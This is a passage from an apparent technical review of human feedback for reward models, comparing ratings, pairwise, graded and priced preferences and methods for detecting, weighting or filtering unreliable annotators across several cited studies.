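Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the standardised and averaged ratings, with a squared-error loss, and another on the preferences, with the Bradley-Terry loss. As a control, they trained both kinds on simulated labels computed by comparing each translation with its reference. They tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations and then used them to train the translation system. A good reward model should give low scores to translations with a high edit rate, so a more negative correlation between score and edit rate is better. The baseline system, without this training, had a BLEU score of 27.0.

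| Labels | Correlation with TER: ratings | Correlation with TER: preferences | BLEU: ratings | BLEU: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.257 | −0.131 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Students | −0.219 | −0.131 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Most consistent students | −0.234 | −0.126 | 28.1 | not given |

Ratings did better at both stages. The researchers trained each translation system three times, and the scores varied so little between runs that the 0.3 BLEU difference is unlikely to be due to chance in training. But all three runs used the same students' labels, and another group of students might have produced a different gap.

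The table gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that more reliable feedback produces better reward models. The gap between ratings and preferences was at least as wide with simulated labels, which contain no human error, so most of it probably comes from how the two reward models learn. Filtering raised the agreement on ratings from 0.28 to 0.51, but the correlation improved only slightly and the BLEU score did not improve. For preferences, filtering made the correlation slightly worse.

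The amount of data is one likely cause, because the students judged the same 800 translations in both formats, which gave the rating model 800 targets but the preference model only 400. Both models were also prone to overfitting, so the researchers added 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts, which supplied about 80% of each model's training batches.

The gains were modest compared with the 32.5 BLEU reached by a system that could compare every new translation with a reference during training. Training directly on the students' ratings, without a reward model, reached 27.5 BLEU. The reward model helped because it could score new translations that no student had seen.

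According to Kreutzer and colleagues, an earlier project failed to improve an online shop's translation system using 148,000 five-star ratings that users had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. The same learning methods worked with simulated ratings, so the researchers attributed the failure to the users' ratings. Those users are closer to the usual idea of a non-expert than bilingual students are. The failure suggests that the conditions under which people rate matter more than the number of ratings, though product titles and TED talks are also very different texts.

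### When ratings and preferences conflict

If annotators rate answer A above answer B, they should also prefer A in a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at $18 an hour, after a qualification round with solved examples. Half the workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other half compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. These workers are the closest to non-experts of all the annotators in the text studies.

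The researchers combined the judgements of three workers per item and checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the direct comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each category:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: A higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: B higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

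The two formats gave the same result for only 41% of pairs. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, they would still have matched for about 33%. Most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats gave opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both had a winner. Ties were common partly because workers rated about 80% of the answers above 4, so most answers fell on the top three steps of the scale.

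Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to the formats, which may lead people to focus on different qualities. In one example, neither answer followed a complicated instruction. Workers who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, marking the second down for breaking more of the rules. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of those two called the first boring.

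But different people worked in each format, and people also disagree within a format. A fourth worker who compared the same pairs agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same count, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Most of the conflict could therefore be ordinary disagreement between workers. Some of it may still come from the format, since combining three workers on each side should have produced closer agreement than matching a single worker against three.

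Using one AI annotator for both formats removes the differences between people. GPT-3.5 gave both ratings and pairwise preferences for 42,000 pairs of answers, and the two agreed for only 42% of the pairs. But GPT-3.5 was a poor annotator, since its choice changed in 47% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They recorded these cases as ties. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the person, the same people would have to judge the same answers in both formats and then repeat both tasks.

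### The yardstick can pick the winner

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They had too few human labels to train reward models, so they trained one on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best one. People then compared the chosen answers with answers from an older OpenAI model.

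Each reward model did better when the evaluation used the same feedback format as its training data. When people compared the answers directly, the preference-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while the rating-trained model raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the answers separately and the researchers compared the ratings, the rating-trained model gained 5 points and the preference-trained model gained 4.3.

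With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the second result is effectively a draw. People favored the preference-trained version when they compared responses, but their ratings didn't clearly favor either version. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, each version won in the format it was trained on. With a different type of reward model, for example, the rating-trained version led by 47.7% to 42.0% on ratings and trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% on comparisons. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the ratings into preferences before training, so the loss function alone can't explain it. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, and both reward models may have learned its habits in each format.

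The environment reward for a simulated robot is the same whichever format the annotators use. Text has no such reward, so a researcher's choice to test by comparison may also determine which format does better.

### Both kinds of label from the same annotators

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and pairwise preferences on the same answers from the same people. Their annotators, contractors for the data company Scale AI, first rated two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

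Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Their guidelines ranked following the instructions as the first criterion and correctness as the second, and included an instruction to search the internet when unsure of a fact. Because the annotators had this much guidance, the results are weak evidence of what untrained people would do.

The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, a far closer match than in the Mechanical Turk study. The two labels were not independent, because an annotator who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The preferences still added information, since annotators consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

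To compare the formats, the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, into a series of reward models. They tried three ways of using preferences. The plain version ignores their strength. The margin version asks for a larger gap in reward when the preference is stronger. The scaled version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

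$$\text{loss} = -m \ln \hat P[\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected}]$$

A "much better" label then counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. The scores on RewardBench were:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled preferences | 93.7 |
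| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Ratings beat plain preferences by 1.5 points, but the lead shrank to 0.3 once the loss accounted for preference strength. With about 3,000 test questions, a difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave.

The best model learned from the ratings first and the preferences second. The final step, extrapolation, extends the change in the network's weights between those two stages by about half. The researchers tried many sizes for this step to find the best one, so the 0.4 points it added are weaker evidence than the 0.7 points from combining the two types of label.

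The comparison may have favoured preferences in two ways. The researchers removed the hardest comparisons, those on which annotators were widely split or had no clear favourite. RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts two answers in the right order, which is what preferences train it to do. It does not test the absolute level of the scores, which ratings supply. The rating-trained model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4 and kept their meaning on the rating scale, so a developer could use it to discard every answer below 3. The best preference-trained model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and can be interpreted only by comparing them with those for other answers to the same prompt.

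This result differs from the one in 2018, when ratings were clearly ahead. Kreutzer and colleagues had a small network and 400 pairs with no measure of preference strength, while Wang and colleagues had a large pretrained model and 6,766 pairs with strength recorded. Any of these differences could explain why the gap closed. The small dataset is not an obvious explanation, though, because Metz and colleagues found that scarce data hurt ratings more than preferences in experiments with simulated robots.

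### Graded preferences

In a graded preference, a format between ratings and pairwise preferences, the annotator compares two samples and also reports how large the difference is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives each grade a number between 0 and 1. With five grades, "better" is 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. These numbers become the weights in the Bradley-Terry loss, where a tie already counts as half a vote for each side.

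When an annotator simply votes for answer A, the loss keeps falling as the model predicts a larger difference in reward between A and B. A graded vote sets a finite target for that difference. If the vote is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that A wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Grades can also make the labels less noisy. Suppose 75% of people would prefer A. With two options, a quarter of the annotators choose B, so some labels are 1 and others are 0. If every annotator instead answers that A is "slightly better", each label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades reduce a reward model's tendency to fit noise. In their experiments, reward models were more accurate with three grades than with two, and more accurate still with five. Adding a certain share of ties to the training data also helped.

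The proof assumes that the average label equals the share of people who would prefer the answer. The researchers compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Without that instruction, the assumption is doubtful. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the correct one, yet most would call it only slightly better. The instruction also asks annotators to predict what others think instead of reporting their own preference, which non-experts may find harder.

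Developers do not always use the grades they collect. Liu and colleagues report that the team behind Meta's language model Llama 3 asked annotators for four levels of preference. In training, the team treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the pairs in the other two.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum used amounts of money instead of grades. Five annotators stated how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one, giving more than 25,000 amounts in total. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that an annotator who named large amounts would not dominate. The annotators reported that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than giving a preference alone.

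The argument for prices rests on a proof that no algorithm can always find the model a person likes best from preferences alone. Suppose one language model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two people agree on both comparisons, but the first cares more about medicine and the second about poetry. Their preference data is identical but they want different models, so any algorithm that uses only this data must choose the wrong model for one of them.

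The proof assumes preferences without errors. Skalse and colleagues showed that random errors can in theory reveal the size of a difference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often people choose an answer reflects how obvious the difference is, not how much it matters.

The paper's most direct test used judgements from experienced annotators. Each annotator compared answers to three prompts, both by stating a preference and by giving a price, and then said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed only on those prompts. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, and training on preferences did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for prices and 33% for preferences. This is good evidence that people can meaningfully state how much better one answer is than another,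 although a real model has to handle far more than three prompts.

The results from full-size training were less clear. Both methods adjusted a language model directly on the annotators' data, without a separate reward model. On new pairs, the price-trained model favoured the answer that people preferred 51.6% of the time and the preference-trained model 51.1%, both barely above the 50% expected by chance. The price-trained model did better when differences with higher prices counted for more (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with GPT-4, the price-trained model won 5.9% of comparisons and the preference-trained model 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures.

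A price describes the difference between two answers, so unlike a rating, it does not show whether both are bad. This matters less for a chatbot than for a robot that can end an episode early, because the chatbot must give one answer to every prompt. The results therefore support asking how much better one answer is, but they do not show that people should rate answers one at a time. They come from five annotators, none of whom the researchers describe as a beginner, so it is also unclear whether non-experts would name sensible prices.

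### A smaller role for non-experts

Some recent projects no longer use people to label the training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model to compare answers and benchmarks to test the result. Its stated aim is to cut costs and allow controlled experiments, not to replace human judgement entirely. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses people only at the end, as a supplementary check on gains already measured with automatic scores. Three non-experts compared 150 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Their errors could distort this evaluation but not the learned reward.

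Where people still supply the training data, they may give several kinds of label at once. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, annotators chose the better of two answers and also marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant. Each mark amounts to a yes-or-no rating of a specific fault, so an annotator can report that one answer is better even though both leak.

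## Finding and correcting unreliable annotators

Two annotators may disagree about a clip because one of them pressed the wrong key, or because they use the rating scale differently, understand the task differently, or want different things from the robot. The right remedy depends on the cause, and some methods for removing careless answers also remove sincere ones.

### Four kinds of poor annotation

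| Cause | Effect on ratings | Effect on preferences | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A clip gets the wrong rating | The worse clip wins | Yes |
| Personal scale | Pooled ratings can put clips in the wrong order | None, if one person judges both clips | Yes, if raters get clips at random |
| Misunderstood task | The wrong behaviour gets high ratings | The wrong behaviour wins | No, if the same people give them |
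| Different view of what is good | The reward model blends several goals | The reward model blends several goals | No |

Random errors eventually average out, but they can do great harm first. In a test for *Residual Reward Models*, a simulated annotator reversed a fixed share of its preferences at random while a robot arm learned to press a button. An existing preference method succeeded in 16% of trials with 10% of labels reversed, and in 2.3% with 15% reversed. Success rates rose to 98.8% and 46.0% when the reward model only had to correct a rough reward formula that the researchers had written by hand. Someone has to write that formula, but a crude one can be enough. The allowance for random answers in the Bradley-Terry loss takes less work and addresses the same problem.

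Differences in annotators' strictness affect ratings but not pairwise preferences. Suppose a strict annotator rates a good clip 3 out of 5, and a lenient annotator rates a mediocre clip 4. A reward model trained on both ratings learns that the mediocre clip is better. If either annotator compared the two clips directly, they would pick the good one.

An annotator who misunderstands the task can give the same labels as one who understands it but has a different view of what is good. For example, someone who thinks the Half Cheetah robot is supposed to stay steady will favour slow, steady clips, and so will someone who knows the goal is speed but thinks a robot that keeps falling over is useless. A researcher would want to correct the first person and might want to learn from the second, but can't tell them apart from their ratings or preferences alone, and so has to ask.

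### When disagreeing with the reward is not a mistake

Experiments usually count a label as wrong if it contradicts the environment reward. But in some comparisons, most of the volunteers for *Residual Reward Models* chose the clip with the lower total reward, even though they could see both totals. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened.

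People may also judge a clip by more than the reward it contains. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one. Most people would presumably still prefer the second.

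Regret captures this difference. For a clip $\sigma$ in a task where actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward inside the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that anyone could still earn from state $s$. Regret is zero if every action was the best one available. Suppose safe driving from now on is worth 10, a crash is worth −50 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts with prospects of 10 and ends with prospects of −50, so its regret is 60. The second starts with prospects of 5, loses 5 and ends with prospects of 10, so its regret is 0.

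To test this on people, the researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and asked them to compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of streets. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers then put either regret or summed reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and measured how well it predicted preferences that they had held back:

| What the formula uses | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual answer |
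|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 50%) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the losses. The regret formula predicts people's answers better, but both formulas leave most of the variation in those answers unexplained. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret formula more often produced a near-optimal policy. With 180 or more, both formulas always did, although the regret formula usually had slightly higher returns.

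Regret is also harder to use because it assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which non-experts often cannot do. Training also has to re-estimate $V^*$ for every reward function it considers. The researchers approximated $V^*$ from a prepared set of policies. Still, their result means that some labels that look like errors under summed reward are sound judgements about where the clip was heading. People giving ratings may judge clips in the same way, but the study collected only preferences.

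### Teaching the task first

Training annotators is the most direct way to prevent misunderstandings, and it works the same way for ratings and preferences. Participants in the delivery study first read instructions that expressed every reward in dollars, then steered the van through several small maps that each taught one or two rules. After giving 40 to 50 preferences, they answered questions about the task. The researchers discarded the data of people who scored poorly and of anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not.

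Every participant received this training, so the study cannot show how much it improved the labels. Example clips do not guarantee understanding either. White and colleagues showed participants good and bad examples, but one Cheetah run with ratings still failed.

Training also has a drawback when annotators are supposed to contribute their own judgement. The more precisely the instructions define a good clip, the more the labels reflect the researcher's opinion. That is desirable for a van with a known destination, but less so for a chatbot, because the researcher may want to learn the annotators' opinions.

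### Putting raters on one scale

Researchers can correct for strict and lenient raters by standardising each person's ratings to the same average and spread, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with the students who rated translations. Pairwise preferences don't need this correction.

Standardising each annotator's ratings assumes that everyone rated clips of similar quality. Suppose Ana rates clips from the first hour of training and gives an average of 2, while Ben rates clips from the last hour, which are better, and gives an average of 4. Both use the scale in the same way, with a standard deviation of 1, so their raw ratings are already comparable. Standardising turns Ana's 3 into +1 and Ben's 4 into 0, which wrongly ranks Ana's clip above Ben's.

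This can easily happen in online training, where contractors work in shifts and the agent improves between them. Assigning clips at random avoids the problem, but it requires an existing collection of clips. Researchers can instead show every rater the same few reference clips and estimate each person's strictness from those alone. Showing those clips again later would also reveal whether a rater's standards had drifted.

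A second drawback of standardising is that it sets each rater's average to zero. If everyone has seen only bad clips, the standardised ratings no longer show that the clips were bad. Reference clips preserve that information if the researcher knows how good they are.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking the same question more than once reveals annotators who contradict themselves, whether they give ratings or pairwise preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions in two existing datasets. These were PRISM, in which people scored a chatbot's answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

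PRISM found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. PluriHarms never showed anyone the same request twice, so it looked for requests with the same meaning in different words. Among 281 pairs of ratings of such requests, 17% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

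Some of these contradictions may come from careful annotators. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Four looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. In one case, a person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

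The researchers inferred these causes from the content of the exchanges, so the shares are informed guesses. They report that contradictions persisted among people who had passed attention checks, although an inattentive person could also have produced the three scores for "Hello". They also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so employers could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

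Repeated questions cannot reveal every problem. A person will pass the test if they always take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the researcher meant "informative", if they rate very strictly, or if they have consistently misunderstood the task. Both datasets contain scores on long scales, where small changes of mind are easy to see, so the results do not show whether preferences would be more stable.

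### Majority votes

When several people judge the same pair of clips, the researcher can train on the majority's choice. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the probability that at least two are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If three annotators independently judge a pair and each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the pair shows frantic movement that most people mistake for speed, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting favors the more common judgment, so it corrects occasional slips but makes shared misunderstandings worse. Ratings can be combined in a similar way by taking the mean or median of several people's scores, which also partly offsets differences in how people use the scale.

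Voting also reduces the number of pairs a researcher can label. With 700 labels, a researcher can label 700 pairs once or about 233 pairs three times. A reward model trained on many similar pairs already averages out some of the errors. In that situation, a label that is right with probability $p$ carries roughly $(2p-1)^2$ times the signal of an error-free label. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the 700 single labels carry about as much signal as 112 error-free ones, and the 233 majority votes about as much as 75. With such annotators, it would therefore be better to label more pairs, or at least to train on all three votes instead of only the winner.

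### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The majority vote of all three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best annotator alone. A weighted vote avoids this if it gives the first annotator more weight than the other two together.

The researcher can find the best annotator without an answer key, because accurate people agree with others more often if errors are independent. In this example, the best annotator agrees with each of the other two on 58% of pairs, while those two agree with each other on 52%. But measuring such small differences takes hundreds of shared pairs.

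*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied this idea to preference-based RL. Every annotator labels the same pairs, and each answer is recorded as +1 or −1. The method builds a covariance matrix, which measures how strongly any two annotators' answers vary together. The matrix's leading eigenvector, the single pattern that explains the most agreement, gives each annotator a weight. The label for each pair is the sign of the weighted sum of the answers.

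The researchers tested the method with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people. Most of the simulated people had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in humans. On three simulated robots, agents trained on the weighted votes usually outperformed both agents trained on majority votes and agents trained on any one person's preferences. The advantage was greatest when error rates varied widely within the crowd. The researchers call these results preliminary. They ran each test ten times and averaged six runs, dropping the best two and the worst two.

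The method assumes that errors are independent and that most of the crowd wants the same thing. If most people share a misconception, they get high weights because they agree, and the few who understood the task get low weights. A crowd of seven also uses seven labels for every pair, so the extra accuracy has to make up for a much smaller variety of clips.

For ratings, the closest equivalent comes from Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their trainers call a single action "right" or "wrong", which amounts to a two-class rating. If a trainer judges correctly with probability $C$, the feedback multiplies the action's weight in the policy by

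$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of times the trainer said "right" minus the number of times they said "wrong". One "right" from a trainer with $C = 0.8$ multiplies the weight by 4. With $C = 0.5$ it changes nothing, and with $C = 0.2$ it divides the weight by 4, so a trainer who is usually wrong becomes useful in reverse. The method starts without knowing $C$. It alternates between estimating which actions are best and estimating how reliable each trainer is, until the two sets of estimates fit together.

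Erskine and colleagues also used simulated trainers, and their agent received the environment reward as well as the feedback. The feedback changed the policy directly instead of training a reward model. Their work therefore shows how to weight raters, but not how much weighting would improve a reward learned from ratings. A longer rating scale would make weighting raters harder, because the method would have to estimate how each rater uses the scale as well as how accurate they are.

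### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an annotator

An annotator who mixes up the keys for an entire session is wrong almost every time. Filtering would discard these labels, although they contain as much information as correct ones. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, recover that information by adding a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

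$$\hat P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

If clip A's predicted return is 1 higher than clip B's, an annotator with a trust value of 1 is expected to choose clip A 73% of the time. With a trust value of 0, the expected rate is 50% whatever the clips show, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the reward model. With a trust value of −1, the expected rate is 27%, and a vote for clip B raises the predicted reward of clip A.

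Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. A person's trust value rises when their answers agree with the current reward model and falls when they contradict it. Unlike the weighted vote, this method does not require people to label the same pairs, so the whole labeling budget can go to new pairs.

The method's weakness is that the labels fit two opposite solutions equally well. Flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but the agent then learns to do the opposite of what people want. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so that the first updates follow the majority. In simulations with ten annotators where reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, this found the correct direction in about 99% of runs, compared with about 57% when starting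 from large random rewards. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the method chose the wrong direction in all 200 runs.

The researchers then trained agents with four simulated annotators, one of whom favoured the worse clip. Each result averages ten runs:

- **Sweeping a puck into a hole.** The new method succeeded in about 85% of trials, against 100% for an agent trained on the environment reward. RIME, which looks for individual wrong labels, reached about half the new method's rate, and PEBBLE stayed near zero.
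- **Cheetah-run.** The new method earned a return of about 800, and RIME, the best of the rivals, earned at most 570.

The competing methods do not use the annotators' identities, so part of the new method's gain comes from having more information. Its lead was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random. The researchers also adapted an older crowdsourcing model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the probability that each annotator reports the correct answer. On Walker, with two reliable annotators, two who answered at random and one whose answers were reversed, the adapted model levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for the new method.

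A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. On Walker, with 500 comparisons and five annotators, two of them reliable and three random, replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the return from 263 to 533. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons.

Real annotators probably seldom reverse all their answers. When a simulated annotator reversed only some of them, its trust value was near zero, so the method gave its answers little weight. A single trust value also cannot describe someone who recognises falls correctly but misjudges speed. All the tests used preferences from simulated annotators, but the formula of Erskine and colleagues shows that two-class ratings can be reversed in the same way.

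### What filtering removes

Removing unreliable annotators can change the aggregate labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

The 13 points are the gap between the two groups, although the paper's summary describes them as the effect of filtering. If the groups are equally large, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

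The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it does not average out. But the scale may explain part of this pattern, because anyone who rates most requests near the top has little room to contradict themselves, and someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent. A consistency filter might therefore favour people who rate almost everything as harmful over people who weigh each case. There is no answer key to establish which ratings are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

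Filters that remove individual labels have a similar problem, because a surprising label may come from a hard case rather than a mistake. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested a version of RIME's filter on preferences from real crowdworkers. On six running and hopping tasks with labels from 100 people, it raised the average score from 60.7 to 67.3. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten people, it made almost no difference on average (62.5% success against 62.7%) and lowered the result on three. The researchers think it discarded informative labels on close calls. They say it also did harm on most tasks with near-expert behaviour, but in their published scores it is level or ahead on all three of those tasks. The measured harm from this filter is therefore small, at two to three points on a few tasks, which is within the variation between runs.

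One method keeps the conflicting labels. It trains four reward predictors and mixes them in proportions that depend on the clip, so that one can specialise in stability, for instance, and another in forward progress. On the running and hopping tasks, this raised the average from 77.4 with a single predictor to 84.3. With the same number of labels, the advantage was negligible when they came from ten people but large when they came from 100, which suggests that it comes from handling different opinions. But the mixture does not depend on who judged the clip, and the agent still receives one blended reward, so a group with unusual preferences does not get its own reward function.

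Majority voting removes minority views more thoroughly than most filters. Suppose 30% of annotators sincerely prefer a steady robot to a fast one, and each pair goes to randomly chosen people. With one annotator per pair, the steady robot is preferred in 30% of the labels. With a vote of three this falls to 22%, and with a vote of 15 it falls to 5%. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference in reward from how often labels disagree, so a vote of 15 raises the fast robot's apparent advantage from 0.85 to 2.9, even though 30% of annotators still prefer the steady one.

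Reversing the votes of annotators with negative trust values can be worse for a minority than ignoring its votes. If annotators who prefer steady robots to fast ones disagree with the majority on most of the pairs they judge, their trust values can become negative, and each vote for a steady robot then counts as a vote for a fast one.

Before anyone removes annotators, reliability estimates can also help to find a minority who consistently answer differently from the rest, a pattern that random slips would not produce. In a small test, Chhan and colleagues showed that the weights from their eigenvector can reveal such a minority. The researcher can then ask those people what they were looking for, and decide whether to explain the task again or train a separate reward model on their answers.
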